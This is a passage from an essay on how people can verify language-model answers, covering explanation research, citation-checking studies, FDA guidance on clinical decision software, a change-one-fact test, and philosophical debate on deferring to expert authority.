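Running the calculation as code makes the answer more accurate and easier to repeat. In the tests of medical formulas, Python removed most of one small language model's arithmetic errors but didn't correct wrong formulas, and even the benchmark's official programs contained mistakes. Code also isn't the best thing to show most people. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared code with citations that open a small window showing the analysis steps and their results. People rated wrong claims about data as less accurate with these citations than with code, presumably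 because the steps were easier to follow. The retiree would probably find a year-by-year table of her balance more useful than a program.

### When explanations help

Fok and Weld argue that research on AI explanations had produced mixed results because an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. They use a maze as an example. If an AI system only claims that the maze has a way out, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can check it within seconds by following it with a finger.

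Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people working with the AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but the explanation seems to have added nothing beyond the recommendation and a confidence score. Most of those 24 used explanations that showed which facts had influenced the system, such as highlighted words in a review. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

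The benefit of a checkable answer is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI system is right with probability a, and a person who rejects its answer and works alone is right with probability h. If they can always tell whether the system is right, together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a) × h.

Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time and a person is right half the time. If the person can check the system's answers, they will be right 90 percent of the time. Without a way to check, they can be right 80 percent of the time by always accepting the system's answer, or 50 percent by ignoring it.

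The retiree's problem is closer to a variation on the maze in which the person must decide which of three exits is nearest. Showing a path to one exit doesn't help, because the person can't see whether another is shorter. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. Similarly, one worked sum at a 2 percent return lets the retiree check the sum but not the choice of 2 percent. Showing her the answers at 1, 2 and 3 percent side by side lets her see how much the result depends on the return.

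Many explanations don't let the reader check the answer, and they can do harm. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, some came with an explanation, and some came with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that at least some read it closely.

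### How often people check

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students rarely looked at the references. They looked most often with ChatGPT, moving the cursor over about 22 percent of its references and clicking on about 12 percent. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study is small and its data come from July 2025, but other studies have had similar findings. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and found that citations raised their trust without making them feel a need to check. When they did check, they often used the same sources as Copilot.

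Low rates like these remove most of the benefit in the formula above. If the person there checks one answer in eight and accepts the rest, the gain falls from 10 percentage points to a little over 1.

Professionals also skip checks. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 researchers admitted to copying references into their papers without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* checked the language model's answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, asked it further questions, and sometimes looked at its sources. Even with a doctor's training, gut feeling is a poor way to tell a kidney function of 31 from one of 43.

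In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker more were more likely to follow its advice, while those who trusted it less turned to the evidence. The more trusting people were therefore more exposed to a wrong answer and less likely to discover it.

An answer's design can make it easier to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews studies in which people often ignored links to other websites but paid more attention to evidence inside the answer, such as in a drop-down box. People who verified the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the answer, though some still relied on it too much. A language model that quotes the 4 percent rule could add "tested for 30 years, with at least half in stocks" in the same sentence, so the retiree could see that the rule doesn't fit her without opening anything.

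### The FDA's test of independent review

US law contains a version of Fok and Weld's requirement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Since 2016, the law has excluded software that advises health professionals from the device category if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient.

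The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it and which patients it covers
- which facts it needs and how to obtain them
- how the method works, what data it rests on and how well it did in tests, in plain language
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any that are missing or unexpected

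This list covers most of the checks on both of the retiree's answers, including the reference case, the inputs and the formula. The guidance also mentions giving the date or version of any clinical guideline. In one of its examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and flags any expected information missing from the medical record.

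Software for urgent decisions generally can't pass, because the professional has no time to review anything. The FDA also warns that people rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. It treats a prediction of a patient's future risk of heart trouble more leniently than a prediction for the next 24 hours.

At a town hall in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said the revision left the criteria in the law unchanged. It added advice to describe sources in plain language and to put the most important information first, so that professionals aren't overloaded. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An official said that software using a language model may meet the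 fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

The test is whether a professional could review the recommendation, which is easier to establish than whether they will. According to the guidance, some developers may need to test this with users, but the officials gave no specific advice on what the test should show. People seldom open sources, so a product could display everything on the list and still lead busy doctors to accept its mistakes.

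The exclusion also doesn't cover software that advises patients or their carers. The FDA treats such software as a device no matter how well its advice is explained. One example is a program that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose from what they are about to eat.

### Change one fact and ask again

Anyone can run this test without opening a source or knowing the formula. The user asks the question, then asks it again in a new conversation with one fact changed. Before reading the second answer, the user decides which way it should move and, if possible, by roughly how much. The table shows what the retiree should see if the language model calculates with a 2 percent return, and what she will see if it repeats the 4 percent rule.

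| What she changes | Calculation | 4 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $26,790 | $24,000 |
| Savings of $300,000 instead of $600,000 | $13,395 | $12,000 |
| Money has to last until 84 instead of 94 | $36,694 | $24,000 |
| Her first name | $26,790 | $24,000 |

The best test is to change a fact that matters but that the rule ignores, such as the length of the plan, because only the calculated answer will change. Halving the savings doesn't help, because it halves both answers. The last row checks for a different error. If an answer changes when only her name does, it depends on something irrelevant.

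Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a small difference between two answers may be chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated questions about yearly spending, GPT-5.2's answers typically varied by $3,220. The difference between two single answers varies by about √2 times as much, or $4,600. The shorter plan should raise the retiree's answer by $9,900, which is large enough to notice but could still be partly chance. Asking each version three times and comparing the averages reduces the typical variation in the difference to about $2,600.

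The test can also show which formula a language model used. If the 82-year-old woman with weak kidneys gives her weight as 60 kilograms instead of 50, her Cockcroft–Gault result rises from 31 to 37, while her CKD-EPI result stays at 50. A result that doesn't change is sometimes correct. The Ottawa ankle rules are the same for patients aged 40 and 60, because Stiell's team dropped the age criterion after testing it.

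Researchers use larger versions of the same test. Ross and Lo's audit of portfolios varied the facts about 1,000 invented clients, and Riccio and colleagues doubled the weight of a food to see whether the calories doubled. In the second study, several language models raised their calorie estimates by only about 60 percent of the correct increase, so it helps to predict the size of the change as well as its direction. Another version, related to a method in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, reverses the question. The retiree could ask in one conversation whether $30,000 a year is safe and in another whether it is too much. If the answer is yes both times, the answers contradict each other and she should not rely on either.

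An answer can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because changing one fact leaves every other assumption in place. The language model that used a 5 percent return before inflation would raise its answer from $39,031 to $48,146 for the shorter plan, halve it if her savings were halved, and leave it unchanged if only her name were different. To find the mistake, she would have to ask what the language model assumed and whether the 5 percent was before or after inflation.

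## Whether an authority's rule should replace one's own reasoning

A retiree who has checked the 4 percent rule and found nothing wrong with it may still feel she could safely spend 5 percent. She could let that feeling raise her spending a little, or ignore it because the researchers behind the rule know more than she does. Philosophers disagree about which response is rational, though their examples mostly involve doctors, physicists and priests.

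### The argument for ignoring one's own view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued for complete deference in his work on political authority. Under his "normal justification thesis", someone has authority over you if their directives would guide you better than your own judgment in doing what you already have reason to do. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* describes how Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to beliefs in 2012. She argues for pre-emption, in which the fact that an authority believes something replaces your own reasons for and against that belief. You still have those reasons, but you no longer count them, just as a driver who accepts the law stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the price of a ticket.

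Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A published rule could presumably be one too.

The main argument for pre-emption is that it reduces mistakes. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version before criticising it. Suppose you are wrong more often than the authority, and you form your own view first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight where you disagree. When this changes your mind, you make only as many mistakes as the authority, but otherwise you make as many as before, so you reach the authority's level only by always following it.

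Zagzebski describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People guess green only about 75 percent of the time, so they are right in about 62.5 percent of cases (0.75² + 0.25²).

### How much a weaker opinion adds

When the answer is a number, we can calculate how much one's own opinion should count. Suppose two estimates have no bias and their errors are unrelated. If the better one has a typical error of s₁ and the weaker one s₂, the most accurate mixture gives the weaker one a weight of

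s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²).

For healthy adults, estimating maximum heart rate as 220 minus age has a typical error of about 10 beats per minute and almost no bias. A man who guesses his maximum from how hard his heart pounds on the stairs might be off by 30. If he combines the two estimates, his guess should get a weight of 100 / (100 + 900), or 10 percent, which reduces the typical error from 10 beats to 9.5.

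Even this small gain depends on his guess containing new information. If he starts from the same facts as the rule and only adds his own mistakes, giving his guess any weight makes the answer worse. The table gives the mixture's typical error in beats.

| Weight on his own guess | Unrelated errors | Same facts, extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 11.5 |
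| 50% | 15.8 | 17.3 |

In the last column, pre-emption is exactly right. In the middle column it is slightly wrong, but the man can gain at most half a beat by including his guess and can lose almost six by giving it the same weight as the rule. If he thinks his typical error is 20 beats when it is really 30, he will use the formula to give his guess a weight of 20 percent and gain nothing. Someone who knows little about a subject, and has little idea how little they know, should therefore behave much as Zagzebski recommends.

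Lackey replies that people could get the same accuracy without pre-emption by giving the authority's view so much weight that it always prevails. Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, objects that the weight should reflect how reliable the authority is, in which case the authority's view won't always prevail. In his example, an authority gives a claim a 55 percent chance of being true and a layperson gives it 10 percent. If the layperson considers the authority twice as trustworthy as herself, the weighted average is 40 percent, so she disbelieves a claim that the authority believes. By the arithmetic above, this is clearly a mistake if her 10 percent comes from evidence the authority has already used, but it may not be if she knows something the authority doesn't.

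### Recognising an absurd verdict

Zagzebski says a patient can stop regarding a doctor as an authority if the doctor tells the patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey asks how the patient could reach that conclusion. The advice is absurd only in light of what the patient already knows about pills, and using that knowledge is the kind of weighing that pre-emption rules out.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails and defends a narrower view. An expert's verdict pre-empts only the layperson's reasons from the expert's own field, which the expert has presumably considered. The layperson can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and what other experts say. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, for example, the patient can reason that almost anyone would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors wrote them, so this doctor is probably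 alone. Grundmann tests this view on eight absurd verdicts and finds that a layperson could reject six of them this way. He accepts that a patient in an isolated community with no other source of medical knowledge might have no good reason to refuse the pills, although the danger might require a second opinion.

The narrower view works fairly well when a language model's answer is wildly wrong, but it doesn't help when the wrong answer is believable. A user can reject the kidney clearance of 0.35 mL/min, for example, by looking up the usual range.

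Lackey also proposes a compromise in which you follow the authority unless you are certain it is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, this improves your record only if the authority is wrong in more than half of the cases where you feel certain it is. Grundmann doubts that laypeople meet this standard. He cites research by the psychologist David Dunning showing that people who know little about a subject are often confident for bad reasons, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

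The Monty Hall puzzle is one of Grundmann's examples. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another that has no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but about 85 percent of people stay with their first choice because the two remaining doors seem equally likely to hide the car.

Requiring someone to be right more than half the time assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A person needs less confidence to depart from a rule in a cautious direction, as the Ottawa doctors did when they ordered extra X-rays, than in a risky one.

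### What a person gives up by deferring

Pre-emption also excludes reasons that support the authority's view. *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger's (2022) survey of the debate, describes Katherine Dormandy's argument that this wastes evidence. If an expert's opinion makes a claim 90 percent likely, the odds are 9 to 1. An independent reason that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95 percent. Defenders of pre-emption answer that the expert has usually considered that reason already, so the layperson would be counting it twice. Jäger is not convinced that double counting occurs. Whether it does seems to depend on the case, for the same reason as in the heart-rate table.

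A second loss is understanding. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see which of their own reasons are right and where the others go wrong, not to discard those reasons and adopt the teacher's view. Grundmann replies that a person can accept the expert's answer first and then practise reasoning towards it, as students do with the answers at the back of a textbook. Once the person's reasoning regularly leads to the right answer, they can rely on it.

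That reply is reasonable, but understanding can't always wait until the answer is settled, because one often needs it to know whether a published rule applies at all. A retiree who knows that Bengen looked for the worst 30-year period can see that a 50-year retirement needs a lower rate. If she knows only the figure of 4 percent, she has no reason to suspect a problem. Lackey adds that people who stop considering other evidence have little else to rely on if their authority turns out to be unreliable.

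Keren defends pre-emption by arguing that trusting people means having a reason not to take certain precautions against them. Parents who hide cameras around the house, for example, don't trust the babysitter. Weighing your own evidence after an expert has spoken is also such a precaution, so trusting an expert means not doing it. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees. A parent might trust a babysitter enough not to use cameras, for example, but still phone during the evening. Jäger adds that Keren's argument doesn't show when complete trust is rational.

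The dispute is not settled. Lackey, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises the further problem of experts who abuse their position. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a more limited form of pre-emption, under which people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a narrow range of cases. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, responds to the ten most common objections.

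### A rule's authors have never met the user

Grundmann's version of pre-emption applies only if the layperson has no reason to think she has relevant evidence the expert hasn't considered. He believes laypeople usually have no such reason. He argues that experts don't need to know every detail of what laypeople have seen, as long as they have considered evidence of that type.

Deferring to an authority works for general questions, such as whether a vaccine causes autism, because researchers can study the pattern without hearing from every parent. It works less well for questions about one person. When Fox and Haskell proposed 220 minus age as a formula for maximum heart rate, they could see in their data that people of the same age have different maximums. But they could not have known that a particular woman of 50 would see 186 on her chest strap. If the reading is right, her maximum is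 higher than the 170 the rule gives, and any expert who saw it would agree.

Jäger describes how Constantin and Grundmann deal with similar cases. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and doesn't see it. Constantin and Grundmann say the question no longer belongs to the astronomer's field of expertise, because looking is at least as good as the astronomer's method. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose authority if the comet appeared as predicted.

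If we weigh the evidence, we don't have to decide whose field the question belongs to. If a laboratory test measures someone's maximum heart rate with a typical error of 2 beats, the formula above gives the rule of thumb a weight of 4 / (4 + 100), or about 4 percent. The rule's weight falls gradually as the person's own evidence gets better.

Nearly everyone can think of something about themselves that the people who wrote a rule didn't know. Treating every such fact as an exception is a mistake, and the same mistake explains most of the "broken legs" (facts that justify overriding a rule) that people think they have found. A useful test is whether the rule's writers would have changed their answer if they had known the fact.

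| Rule | What the user adds | Would the authors change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | The money has to last 50 years | Yes. They tested periods of up to 30 years. |
| 4 percent | Stocks feel likely to do well | No. The rule has to work in bad markets too. |
| 220 − age | A reliable reading above the predicted maximum | Yes. It shows directly that the prediction is too low. |
| 220 − age | Being unusually fit | Hardly. Fitness and other facts barely improved predictions for healthy people. |

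In each "yes" row, the new fact has a known connection to how the rule works. A user may not know enough to judge that connection, but a language model can explain it and estimate how much the fact should change the answer.

Goals are another limit on a rule's authority. Researchers know more than the retiree about past returns, but she knows better whether she wants to leave money to her children. If the researchers who wrote a rule chose a goal for her, their expertise gives her no reason to adopt it.

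Pre-emption also offers little help when authorities disagree. Morningstar puts the safe withdrawal rate at 4.1 percent, while Anarkulova and colleagues put it at 2.31 percent. Some defenders of pre-emption recommend suspending judgement, but a retiree has to spend something this year. Lackey would have her treat the researchers as advisers and weigh their findings as jurors weigh testimony from opposing experts.

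An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't explain the test results or respond to the patient's doubts, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't state it flatly. A language model is in a similar position when it repeats a rule but can't identify whom the rule was made for.

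Repetition doesn't give a rule more authority. Keren distinguishes between laws, which can create a reason where there was none, and expert opinions, which can only pass on reasons the expert already has. Once the law requires people to drive on the left, everyone has a good reason to do so. But when 18 textbooks print 220 minus age, the evidence for it is still what Fox and Haskell had. Likewise, a language model that finds the 4 percent rule on 50 websites has no more evidence for it than the original source provided.

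### Deferring to experts in general

A similar debate took place online in 2017. Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people's confidence in a belief should nearly always depend mainly on the views of their equals and superiors on the subject, and very little on the arguments they personally find most persuasive.

One suggestion from that discussion is to keep two estimates. A person might say that a claim looks 80 percent likely "by my lights" but that they believe it at 60 percent after allowing for other people's views. The first number is often more useful to tell others, because it lets them combine separate judgements without counting the same opinions twice. A language model could similarly tell the retiree that her own figures support spending $26,790 a year and that Morningstar's rate gives $24,600, and explain why the two differ.

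Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book published the same year. Lewis had posted his essay on the discussion site LessWrong as Thrasymachus, and a reader warned in a comment on it that Yudkowsky's target was broader than Lewis's strong version of modesty. Yudkowsky suspects that some of modesty's appeal comes from self-doubt and worries about status, but he also says that people should discuss an idea on its merits before analysing its supporters.

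In one of his examples, his wife had severe winter depression that standard light therapy had not cured, so he filled their home with far more bulbs than a normal treatment uses, and she seemed to get better. He argues that researchers often have little incentive to test such ideas, so the lack of an official recommendation doesn't mean that experts considered and rejected them.

This is a fair point about what experts know, and it fits Grundmann's condition about evidence they haven't considered. But it is weak evidence for trusting one's own judgement, because one recovery could have other causes and people whose experiments fail rarely write about them. Trying more light was also cheap and fairly safe, while the same reasoning would be much riskier for someone changing the dose of a blood thinner.

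### What developers tell language models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its language model to behave. The version published in January 2026 says that Claude should follow the evidence and express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. It also says that Claude can give frank advice that fits a person's situation, instead of being cautious to protect itself.

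OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, calls for answers that reflect the weight of the evidence and draw on reliable sources. On medical, legal and financial questions, it tells the assistant to give people the information they need to decide for themselves, without giving regulated advice, and to suggest a professional where appropriate.

These passages are closer to Lackey's view than to Zagzebski's because they treat expert positions as evidence. The passages differ more on individual advice. OpenAI's wording clearly allows a language model to explain the 4 percent rule and show the retiree how long $600,000 would last at different returns. It is less clear whether the model may tell her to spend $26,790, even though the calculation is the same.
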